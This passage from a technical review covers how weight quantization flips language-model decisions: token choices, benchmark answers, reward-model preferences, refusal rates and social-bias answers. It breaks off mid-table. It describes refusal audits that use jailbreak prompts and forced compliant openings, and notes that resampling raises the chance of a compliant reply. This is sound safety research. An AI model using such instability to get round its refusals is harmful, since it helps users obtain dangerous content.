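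The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Shrinkage alone never changes a choice, since half of a positive margin is still positive, but it can make a large margin small enough for random error to reverse. Because shrinkage is proportional to the margin, it has little effect at the near-ties that Felicio examined. If $c$ were 0.95 and $b$ zero, a margin of 6 nats would lose 0.3, but a margin of 0.5 would lose only 0.025. With random errors of a typical size of 0.3 nats added, about 53 percent of the shifts at the smaller margin would be downward. Felicio's figures mostly lie between 48.8 and 52.3 percent, which is consistent with mild shrinkage near ties but not much more.

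The measured change in margin also depends on how the margin is defined. Felicio follows the same two tokens before and after the change. Khan and Tiwari compare the original first choice with whichever other option scores highest afterwards. When there are several rivals, random error is likely to raise the score of one of them, so Khan and Tiwari's margin tends to fall even if the errors have no consistent direction. In Laya, 4-bit rounding lowered margins by a roughly constant 0.43 nats rather than in proportion to their size, which fits neither account neatly. But Laya is a small, unusual model, and only 4 percent of its familiar test items had margins below 1 nat, so this result is weak evidence about near-ties.

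Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the noise account on reward models, which score replies and are used in training to tell better ones from worse. Here the margin is the difference between the scores of two replies. If a 4-bit copy adds random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to that difference, the preference flips with probability

$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\dfrac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$

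where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. A margin of one $\sigma$ flips about 16 percent of the time, and a margin of two $\sigma$ about 2 percent. The reward models followed this curve fairly closely, and between 89 and 100 percent of their flips occurred at margins below two $\sigma$. The formula still predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and method, typically by 20 to 45 percent.

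The bell-curve prediction did badly for some judges, which are general chat models that compare two replies by answering "A" or "B". It predicted too few flips in two of six cases. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6 percent of verdicts would flip, but 37.6 percent did. This happened because verdicts flipped even at margins of three to five $\sigma$, where a bell curve allows almost no flips. Shewale and colleagues also saw margins shrink under some methods, but accounting for this did not help them predict flips on new comparisons.

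So random error near ties and shrinking margins can both occur in the same model. It is still unclear how often a confident choice changes. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) counted such cases in two models built to make decisions. In the smaller one, questions on which the original was less than 70 percent confident in its first choice made up 16.3 percent of the set but accounted for 86 to 100 percent of the flips, depending on the format. Yet the smaller model's copy in Nvidia's 4-bit format also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had been at least 90 percent confident. Refusals come from chat models, as the judges' verdicts do, so the judges' worrying results are a better guide to refusals than the reward models' reassuring ones. A firm refusal is unlikely to flip, but a wide margin doesn't guarantee that it won't.

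### From one token to a whole reply

Under greedy decoding, a reply stays identical only if no first choice flips along the way. If flips occur independently at a rate $f$, the probability of this for a reply of $n$ tokens is

$(1-f)^n$

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of flipping, about 28 percent of 128-token replies would stay identical (0.99^128 ≈ 0.28). At 0.1 percent, 88 percent would. For 1,000-token replies at a 1 percent flip rate, fewer than one in 20,000 would stay identical. Felicio found that real flips cluster rather than occurring independently, so some replies have several and, at a 1 percent flip rate, probably more than 28 percent of 128-token replies have none.

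Once the two models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so even identical models would then write different things. In *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in models that take both images and text as input, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. After the original and its quantized copy had chosen different tokens, their predictions were 2.84 times as far apart as when both were given the same text. With a second quantization method, the factor was 3.91.

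Different wording doesn't always mean a different decision. "You can stop it with the kill command" and "To stop it, use the kill command" differ from the first token, but both answer the question. Similarly, "Sorry" and "I can't" may both open a refusal. A large numerical disagreement may therefore affect only phrasing, but even a tiny one can determine whether the user gets help if the competing tokens are "You" and "Sorry". Fan and colleagues let a quantized model continue from each of two competing tokens and found a correlation of only 0.23 between the size of the original disagreement and how far the continuations diverged.

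Their first attempt at a fix also showed that matching tokens is a poor target. They tuned a quantized model to imitate the original evenly across all the text the quantized model produced. The first difference from the original came 3.5 tokens later on average, but the two models then diverged about as much as before tuning, and accuracy fell by roughly 2.5 points.

Shewale and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 written solutions to each of 1,000 math problems. In six pairings of a model with a quantization method, the 4-bit copy picked a different solution than the original on 15 to 66 percent of the problems, but the final answer in the chosen solution changed on only 3 to 10 percent. These models were choosing between finished texts instead of writing them, and math problems have many correct write-ups, so the ratio could be quite different for advice or moral questions.

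### The same score with different answers

Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's decisions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured these changes in compressed language models by counting flips, which are answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, not changes in single tokens. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

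The gains cancel the losses even though, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers have smaller margins, which makes them easier to change. In Llama2-70B, the margin, or gap in probability between the top two options, averaged 0.76 on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 percent of this model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

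At those rates, if the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the copy loses 30 of those right answers and changes 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If about half of those 53 change to the correct option, the copy gains 26 right answers. Half is a more likely share than one in three because the other options aren't equally probable under the model. Accuracy then drops from 60 to 59.6 percent, while 56 answers have changed between right and wrong. Another 27 have changed from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues don't count.

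Flips were less common on easy questions than in long calculations. The same 4-bit method flipped 3 to 6 percent of answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 8 to 16 percent on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, two versions of the method flipped 12 to 30 percent. This is consistent with errors compounding, since a longer chain of tokens gives an error more chances to change the answer.

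Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, approach the problem from the answers that stay right. Their correctness agreement (CA) is the share of questions that both models get right. If both have accuracy $\alpha$, then

$\max(0,\, 2\alpha - 1) \le \text{CA} \le \alpha$

Two models that each score 60 percent could share all of their right answers or as few as a third of them, which would put their agreement at 20 percent. These are the arithmetic limits, and the actual copies in the flip counts above are far from the lower one. But Rababah and colleagues found that individual answers shifted when they converted four models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to llama.cpp formats between 8 and 2 bits, even where accuracy and perplexity held steady. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that this measure and the flip count come from the same two-by-two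 table of right and wrong answers, so anyone who knows both accuracies can convert one into the other.

Shewale and colleagues tested a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, which chose the better of two replies 88.41 percent of the time in BF16 and 88.38 percent of the time in a 4-bit format. The 4-bit copy changed 119 of 2,985 choices, but accuracy barely moved because 60 changes were for the worse and 59 for the better. Losses and gains don't always balance. With plain 4-bit rounding, a smaller model lost 258 correct choices and gained 110, and its accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. Changes from the same rounding became rarer as models grew, falling from 12.3 percent of choices at 0.6 billion weights to 1.6 percent at 8 billion.

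A flip count also doesn't measure how the flips affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on math problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Label churn in refusal tests has a similar limitation.

If rounding errors mostly decide near-ties, they should promote the answer that was already in second place, so a quantized model should mostly make mistakes the original was already prone to. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this pattern in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The quantized agents' failures had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the originals, and only 0.18 percent were new. Gemma-4 already tended to invent plausible tools that didn't exist, and quantization made it do so more often. If choices that reflect a model's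 goals behave in the same way, rounding would mainly strengthen tendencies the original already had and would seldom create new ones. Invented tool names are narrow evidence for this, and an existing tendency can itself be dangerous if it becomes common enough.

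## What weight quantization does to refusal

Several groups have compared how often quantized chat models and their originals refuse requests, and their results conflict. Some found that refusal rates dropped by tens of points in some 4-bit copies. Others found almost no change, or copies that refused more often. Kaya lists several of these audits, including one of 66 quantized variants that used a language model as the judge and checked it against human labels. No quantization method in that audit was consistently the safest.

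### Copies that write well but refuse less

Developers usually check that a quantized model still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether passing that check makes a separate test of refusal unnecessary. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Forty were GGUF files, from 16 bits per weight down to roughly 2, and eleven were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies. One quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference text.

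In ten combinations, BERTScore held steady, rose, or fell by no more than about 2 points, but the refusal rate dropped by more than 11 points:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
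| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (GGUF) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (GGUF) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (GGUF) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies are in this table, compared with three of the 34 compressed GGUF files. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B are left out because their writing got much worse too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Neither 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B is in the table.

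Kadadekar also paired each measure of quality with each measure of safety, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, the two measures tended to rise together in some models and move in opposite directions in others. Each model contributes only a handful of formats, so any one of these correlations is weak evidence. The ten copies in the table are more direct evidence.

Some of the losses look less reliable given how Kadadekar counted refusals. The audit used two methods, searching replies for typical refusal phrases and having a language model judge them. By the judge's labels, the largest change was 56.8 points among AWQ copies and 51.4 among GPTQ copies. The table has larger losses, so its figures must come from the phrase search. Also by the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 13.6-point loss in the table would have missed the audit's 10-point threshold under that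 method. Kadadekar reports that all ten cases held up when Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled a set of 11,470 items, but this is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S figure.

The phrase search worked worst on Mistral. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which covers the same 51 combinations, reports a gap of 64 to 71 points between the two measures of Mistral's refusal rate for every GGUF format. If the search misses most of a model's refusals, a drop of 11 to 16 points may only mean that the model has started to word them differently.

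The formats are also hard to compare because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in other engines. The baselines were all GGUF files, so every AWQ or GPTQ comparison changed the engine as well as the weights. Ollama's defaults show that an engine can alter both the prompt and the choice of tokens. For the two 7-billion-weight models, the baseline was itself an 8-bit copy.

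Even so, a loss of more than 50 points on the judge's labels is far too large to be ordinary noise. The GGUF results also form a sensible pattern, with refusal on the same labels changing by at most 2.7 points in every format from 8 bits down to Q4_K_M and by up to 16.4 points at Q2_K.

The copies that refused less often also wrote longer refusals, with more varied openings. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten copies in the table and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. Counting distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten. The combined score would need testing on new models, because its weights and cutoffs came from the same 45 copies.

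### Rounding compared with random sampling

In the same month, Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy complied with harmful prompts no more often than the original, and sometimes less often. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine, whose compliance rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

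Raising the temperature made individual decisions much less stable. At a temperature of 1, as many as 53.0 percent of decisions flipped, even when average compliance changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Flips can be this common without much change in the average because of how sampling works. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of refusing a certain prompt at a temperature of 1. Two replies to that prompt will get different labels with probability

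$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$

The average compliance rate is 20 percent, but a user who tries five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one compliant reply. A test that uses greedy decoding could miss this if the model refuses every time.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in models that were not quantized for the test. Across 876 prompts, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. But average compliance across the four models tested was lowest (3.0 percent) at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

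When both models use sampling, comparing one reply from the original with one from the quantized copy is a poor way to judge the effect of quantization, because some of the difference would also appear between two replies from the original.

### An 8-bit copy as a yardstick

Kaya compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with quantized copies of themselves, using greedy decoding and the same prompts for each pair. The main test used 562 harmful requests. For each one, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from a version of the same model with its refusals removed, then let the model continue. This forced start is a sensitive test because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Another language model then labeled each reply by whether it did what the request asked. Kaya first measured how many of these labels change when nothing important has changed.

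The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 8 percent of Qwen2.5's replies, 35 percent of Llama's and 7 percent of Qwen3's matched the original token for token. Label churn was 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 percent, respectively. Compliance shifted by a net +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

Kaya attributes the churn to greedy decoding, because a forced start leaves many replies so close to the line between complying and refusing that changing one early token can determine whether the model complies.

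At 4 bits, churn rose to 18.0, 18.5 and 8.0 percent. Qwen2.5 and Llama had almost the same churn but very different net shifts. In Qwen2.5, 101 labels changed, 68 toward compliance and 33 toward refusal, for a net shift of 6.2 points toward compliance. In Llama, 104 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so the net shift was zero.

At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original weights got different labels on 15.1 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5 and 18.9 percent for Llama. When one run used the original and the other used the 4-bit copy, the labels differed on 18.1 and 19.4 percent. Under a forced start, the 4-bit Llama therefore behaved much like another sample from the original. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 did not, because its labels also varied more between runs than the original's did.

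*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports both churn and lost refusals for six other models. At 4 bits, Phi-3.5-mini had the highest churn, 22 percent, and a refusal-erosion rate of 10 percent. Llama-3.2-1B had nearly the same churn, 21 percent, but half the erosion. Phi-3.5-mini's erosion was already 8 percent at 8 bits. An 8-bit copy was a good baseline for Kaya's three models because its net shift was small in each of them, but it might not be for other models.

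### Two shifts in opposite directions

Users who want a harmful answer can't always write the start of the reply, so Kaya also ran a free start, in which the model opened its own reply to a jailbreak prompt. A jailbreak prompt wraps a request in text meant to get around a model's refusals. The final test used 400 such prompts that had played no part in planning it. Two further sets contained harmless requests, one worded plainly and the other worded like jailbreaks. The net shifts for the standard 4-bit copies, in points, were:

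| Model | Compliance, forced start | Compliance, free start | Refusal of plain harmless requests | Refusal of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Only two of the compliance shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5's compliance rate when it had to continue a compliant opening rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. Llama's rate when it chose its own opening fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent (95 percent interval for the drop, 6.2 to 14.0 points), but its 8-bit copy showed no significant shift on the same prompts.

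Llama's shift also depended on whether the model wrote its own opening. When Kaya forced a generic compliant opening on the same 400 prompts, the shift shrank to −1.3 points and was no longer significant. 4-bit rounding would have seemed to have no effect on Llama in a test that used only forced openings, or on Qwen2.5 in a test that used only free ones.

The last column of the table shows that Llama, which complied with fewer jailbreaks, also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, up from 9.5 to 15.2 percent. This suggests that Llama did not become safer, because it was more likely to refuse a style of writing but no better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, and it rests on 22 changed labels, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in compliance. Qwen3 refused fewer of these harmless requests, down from 21.0 to 12.4 percent.

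Small tests can exaggerate the effect of quantization. On the 200 jailbreak prompts used in the planning stage, Qwen3's compliance rose by 10.0 points, which looked like a substantial loss of safety. On the 400 new prompts, it rose by 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained clear.

The size of the shift did not follow the number of bits or the general quality of the copy. In the forced start, compliance in Qwen2.5 rose by 4.1 points with the finer 4-bit format that uses groups of 32 weights, and by 8.0 points with a recipe that keeps some weights at 6 bits. It fell by 0.7 points with MXFP4, the format that made ordinary text least likely under the model. With MXFP4, Qwen2.5 also failed to stop in about one in ten replies to harmless prompts and wrote an invented next message from the user. This did not happen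 with any other format tested on that model.

### Separating the size of the error from its pattern

Audits might disagree because models respond differently to changes in their weights. A change of a given size might make one model refuse less and another refuse more. If so, any error as large as the rounding error would shift a given model's refusals in the same direction. Alternatively, the direction might depend on the specific pattern of errors in each quantized copy.

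Kaya tested this by altering or replacing the rounding errors. Let $W$ be the original weights and $E$ the rounding errors, so that the 4-bit copy uses $W + E$. In the earlier example, rounding turned a weight of 0.234 into 0.2, an error of −0.034. Reversing the error gives $W - E$, and this weight becomes 0.268. Halving it gives 0.217, and doubling it gives 0.166. Shuffling gives each weight the error of another weight in its group of 64, so the group has exactly the same errors in different places. A Gaussian version replaces the errors with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of weights changes by the same overall amount as it did with the original errors.

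Kaya stored all of these altered models in BF16. Four of them, run on Qwen3-4B's forced start, where there had been no shift, all stayed within 1.1 points of the original model. The two cases that had shown a shift got the full set:

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, in the 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
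| Real error, stored in BF16 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real error, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The real quantization error had about the same effect in BF16 as in the 4-bit file, so the shifts came from the changed weights, not from the software that runs 4-bit models. The six random errors caused average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated shift in both models.

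This is roughly what simple calculus predicts for a small disturbance. Let $e_i$ be the error in weight $i$, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which compliance changes as that weight increases. The net shift is then approximately

$\Delta \approx \sum_i g_i e_i$

The sum is proportional to the errors, so halving every error halves it and reversing every error's sign reverses its sign. If the errors are random, the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The average over many random versions is zero, though any single version can still produce a shift. The sum does not depend directly on how many bits the format uses.

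The fit is only approximate. If the formula held exactly, reversing Llama's error would have raised compliance by 10.3 points, but it rose by 3.7. The part of the shift that changes sign with the error is half the difference between the two results:

$\dfrac{-10.3 - 3.7}{2} = -7.0$

The remaining −3.3 points stayed the same when the error was reversed, so up to a third of Llama's shift may reflect a general tendency to refuse more when its weights are disturbed. For Qwen2.5, the same calculation gives +4.6 points that change sign and +1.6 that don't. Neither reversed version differed significantly from its original model, but each differed clearly from the version with the real error, which is the firmer result.

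Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error. The evidence is fairly strong for Qwen2.5, whose real shift is well outside the range of the six random ones. It is less clear for Llama, because the shifts in its random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the real shift of −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. Two of the three shuffled versions also lowered compliance substantially. It is quite possible that Llama's real shift came from the same wide range of effects and was large by chance.

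That reading still supports the practical conclusion, because a copy's behavior would depend on which random draw it got. But it weakens any suggestion that rounding is worse for refusal than other changes of the same size.

Perplexity can miss changes in refusal. With Llama's error halved, compliance was already 5.8 points lower, but the average log-likelihood of ordinary text had fallen by only 0.005 nats per token, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of about half a percent. One of the Gaussian versions reduced log-likelihood by thirteen times as much but moved compliance by only 0.3 points. Perplexity can also miss refusals lost through KV cache compression. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, report that Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3 percent.

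### How two audits of one model can disagree

Different quantization methods leave different errors in the same weights. In Kaya's copies of Llama, the errors from round-to-nearest had a cosine similarity of 0.32 with those from GPTQ and only 0.07 with those from MXFP4. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5's shift, at +4.8 points, but shifted Llama by only +1.0 points. Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it changed 15.8 percent of the labels for Qwen2.5 and 11.5 percent for Llama.

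Extra bits don't explain why Q4_K_M did better on Qwen2.5. Q4_K_M used 5.00 bits per weight in that model, the same as the format with groups of 32, which did raise compliance.

The MXFP4 result doesn't fit this account neatly. In Llama, MXFP4's errors point in a direction nearly unrelated to that of round-to-nearest's errors, yet MXFP4 lowered compliance more than round-to-nearest did, by 16.0 points. GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points. These drops make a general tendency toward refusal in Llama more plausible, but the three Gaussian versions didn't show one, so the question is still open.

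The two audits that tested both AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B got different results, even for the direction of the change. Kadadekar's copies refused less often than the baseline, by over 20 percentage points. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ copy complied less. The audits used different prompts, judges and conversion software, so different rounding errors are only one possible cause. AWQ and GPTQ also use a calibration text to choose their rounding, so two "4-bit AWQ" copies of the same model can have different weights.

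The two audits agree on Q4_K_M. Kadadekar found that refusal changed by no more than 2.7 points on the judge's labels in any of six models, and Kaya found no significant shift in either of two models. This is encouraging for a very popular format, but neither audit explains why it should be safer. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies after further checks. Kaya built the files without an importance matrix, so files made with one could behave differently.

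### Faulty conversions and unreliable labels

Kaya's failed GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 nats of log-likelihood per token, which is like dividing every token's probability by about 11,000. Allowing 6 bits in some layers didn't help, so the fault was in how GPTQ handled this model. Kaya left the copy out of the analysis.

If quantization damages a model enough that it produces nonsense, the model can look unsafe in an audit of refusal. Its replies don't contain the usual refusal phrases, so a phrase search would count them as lost refusals. A judge limited to the labels "refusal" and "compliance", like Kadadekar's, might do the same. Kaya's judge had a separate label for incoherent replies.

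Some of the 62- and 68-point losses, the largest in Kadadekar's table, may come from damaged copies that could no longer give a proper answer of any kind. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B appeared to write better than the original, but Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* attributes these gains to "degenerate output patterns", including more repetition. Damaged copies are unfit for use, but they are poor evidence that quantization makes a working model more willing to help with harm. This doubt applies less to Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, whose writing scores hardly changed. Converting the models again with different software and checking the replies for nonsense would help show whether damage explains the losses.

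Kaya's labels also have problems. The judge was a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, from the same family as one of the tested models. It agreed with human labels on 78 to 90 percent of replies but missed many harmful ones. It labeled about 21 percent of Qwen2.5's forced-start replies harmful, compared with 38 percent in the human labels. With the human labels, compliance rose by 19.4 points in the tested model's 4-bit copy instead of 6.2, though the interval was very wide, from 6.0 to 33.4.

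Much of the gap between the judge's labels and the human labels comes from replies that were cut short. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85 percent of the replies from the 4-bit Qwen2.5 reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, began to comply and then broke off. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained harmful content, while the human labelers counted replies that had clearly started to provide it. The cutoff probably didn't cause the shift, because the shift was still present when Kaya tripled the limit on a subset of 150 prompts.

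One person, Kaya, produced all the human labels by comparing 400 pairs of replies without knowing which came from the 4-bit copy. This guards against favoring one format, but a second annotator might have disagreed about which replies were refusals. The human labels also cover only the main forced-start test. The evidence for Llama's drop in compliance comes from automated judging, though a second automated judge, Llama Guard, also measured a drop, of 7.2 points.

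All the models in these two audits had fewer than 8 billion weights, and quantization may change larger models less. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* includes a decision model with 27 billion weights, which answered 19,233 questions with at least 90 percent confidence. Its two 8-bit copies changed none of those answers, Q4_K_M changed 4, and Nvidia's 4-bit format changed 28. But those questions did not test refusal, so the results don't show whether a large chat model would still refuse after quantization.

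Shifts in short replies to single prompts are only indirect evidence about goals. But the sum of $g_i e_i$ is not specific to refusal, so any behavior that responds smoothly to the weights could shift in the same way, by an amount that depends on the particular copy. No experiment has yet measured this for choices that extend over many steps.

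## Bias, deception and moral judgment after quantization

Tests of bias, deception and moral judgment record what a model answers, which brings them a little closer to its values than refusal tests, which record only whether it will answer. Most of the bias studies use BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) gives an example in which a man and a woman attend an engineering event and the model has to say which of them is the engineer. If the text doesn't reveal this, the right answer is "unknown", and choosing the man may reflect a stereotype.

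### Flips that cancel out

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested ten chat models and five quantized copies of each on about 85,000 questions from 13 bias datasets. After correction for multiple tests, only 11.4 percent of the overall bias scores changed significantly, and they were about as likely to fall as to rise. But even where the overall score held steady, 13 to 14 percent of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased on BBQ and on a word-association test, as did 21 percent in a set of five-turn conversations.

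The 21 percent figure is the least certain of these. An automated classifier, Llama Guard, labeled the conversations, and the human check of its labels didn't include that dataset. The human annotator confirmed 40 to 55 percent of the changes Llama Guard reported in two other sets of written replies, and 85 to 90 percent in a third. The BBQ and word-association figures don't depend on a classifier, because they come directly from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options.

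Most of the flips occurred on questions where the original model was already unsure. On BBQ, 21 percent of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with 6 percent of the least uncertain. To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues altered the uncertainty of Qwen2.5-0.5B before quantizing it, using 5,322 BBQ questions, half for training and half for testing. They trained one version to favor "can't be determined" over the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain, and another to spread its probability more evenly between the two. After 4-bit rounding, flips were more common in models that had become more uncertain. This fits the small-margin explanation and is better evidence than a correlation. But it comes from one very small model, and the extra training may have changed more than its uncertainty.

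A stable average can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the five copies of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by 10.3 points for questions about short people and rose by 11.0 points for questions about Nigerians. Both intervals exclude zero, but the true effects are probably smaller, because the groups have only 64 and 40 questions and stand out for having the largest shifts.

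Hua and colleagues emphasize a wider range most, from a 14.1-point improvement for short people to an 18.6-point worsening for men. They describe both changes as happening within one model, but the first comes from a copy of Qwen2.5-14B and the second from a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The smaller copy also became 17.0 points more biased on questions about women, so it seems to have worsened in general rather than mainly for men.

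### Losing the answer "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked for new stereotypes in three models at five precisions. They used 12,148 BBQ questions for which the right answer was always "unknown", and ran each question five times at a temperature of 0.3. They then took the questions on which the BF16 model had never given the stereotyped answer and counted how many drew it at least once from each copy:

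| Model | Newly stereotyped, 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Rath and Maliakkal write that perplexity rose by less than 3 percent at 4 bits in all three models, but their detailed results show this only for Mistral. Perplexity was of some use as a warning at 3 bits, especially for Phi. But it was a poor guide to which models gained the most new stereotypes, since Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity and nearly three times as many new stereotypes as Qwen.

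This way of counting can only find increases, because every question starts at zero. If an unchanged model had a 5 percent chance of giving the stereotyped answer, it would avoid it in all five runs 77 percent of the time, and might then give it in the next five. The 8-bit figures are all below 1 percent, which suggests that such luck explains little of the rise at 3 bits. Stereotyped answers also showed a net increase, from an average of 17.5 percent to 24.2 percent.

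The 3-bit copies became worse at withholding judgment, but Rath and Maliakkal's averages give little sign that the copies favored stereotypes more when they named someone. This is a simpler reading than the paper's own conclusion that the models fell back on stereotypes from their original training. "Unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 percent, a loss of 13.3 points. Stereotyped answers gained 6.7 of those points, so answers naming the person who doesn't fit the stereotype must have gained the other 6.6. Among answers that named someone, the stereotyped share fell from about 74 to 66 percent.

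Quantization can also reduce biased answers. Paxton and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and number format, and 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original. In 20 of those 26, the copy also answered "unknown" more often when the text did contain the answer. The most extreme case was an 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B that also rounded the model's intermediate results. Its biased answers fell by 15.1 points and its unwarranted "unknown" answers rose by 16.0, while accuracy barely changed. The copy wasn't fairer in any useful sense, because it reduced bias mostly by declining to answer.

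They also asked every question with five wordings of the instructions. The change in biased answers went in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 combinations. If the directions were random, all five would agree one time in sixteen, or in about three combinations. So some of the shifts were probably systematic, but a test with one wording would often have got the direction wrong.

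### What models write about a stereotype

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would challenge a stereotype in its own words. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found across 13 benchmarks that quantization could reduce toxic language but slightly increased stereotyping in generated text, especially at low precision.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) examined this in two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In the main test, the model had to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. One opening accused parents from a Korean religion of putting their beliefs before their children. The original Qwen wrote that the accusation overlooked the religion's humanist roots. Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that another company trained from Qwen, wrote that many of the children showed signs of social anxiety.

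Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the share of replies that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed between 1.1 points below the original's and 4.4 points above it. Ferrara calculated the bits from the files themselves, and this range includes copies with "3-bit" in their names. On a second set of prompts, the Qwen copies between 8 and 4 bits changed whether any of five replies endorsed the stereotype on 9 to 13 percent of prompts, which is about what repeated sampling from one model would produce. Below 2.8 bits the results were very different:

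| Model | Bits per weight | Replies that only repeat the opening | Change in rebuttals, all replies | Change in rebuttals, replies that continue the article | Change in endorsements, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
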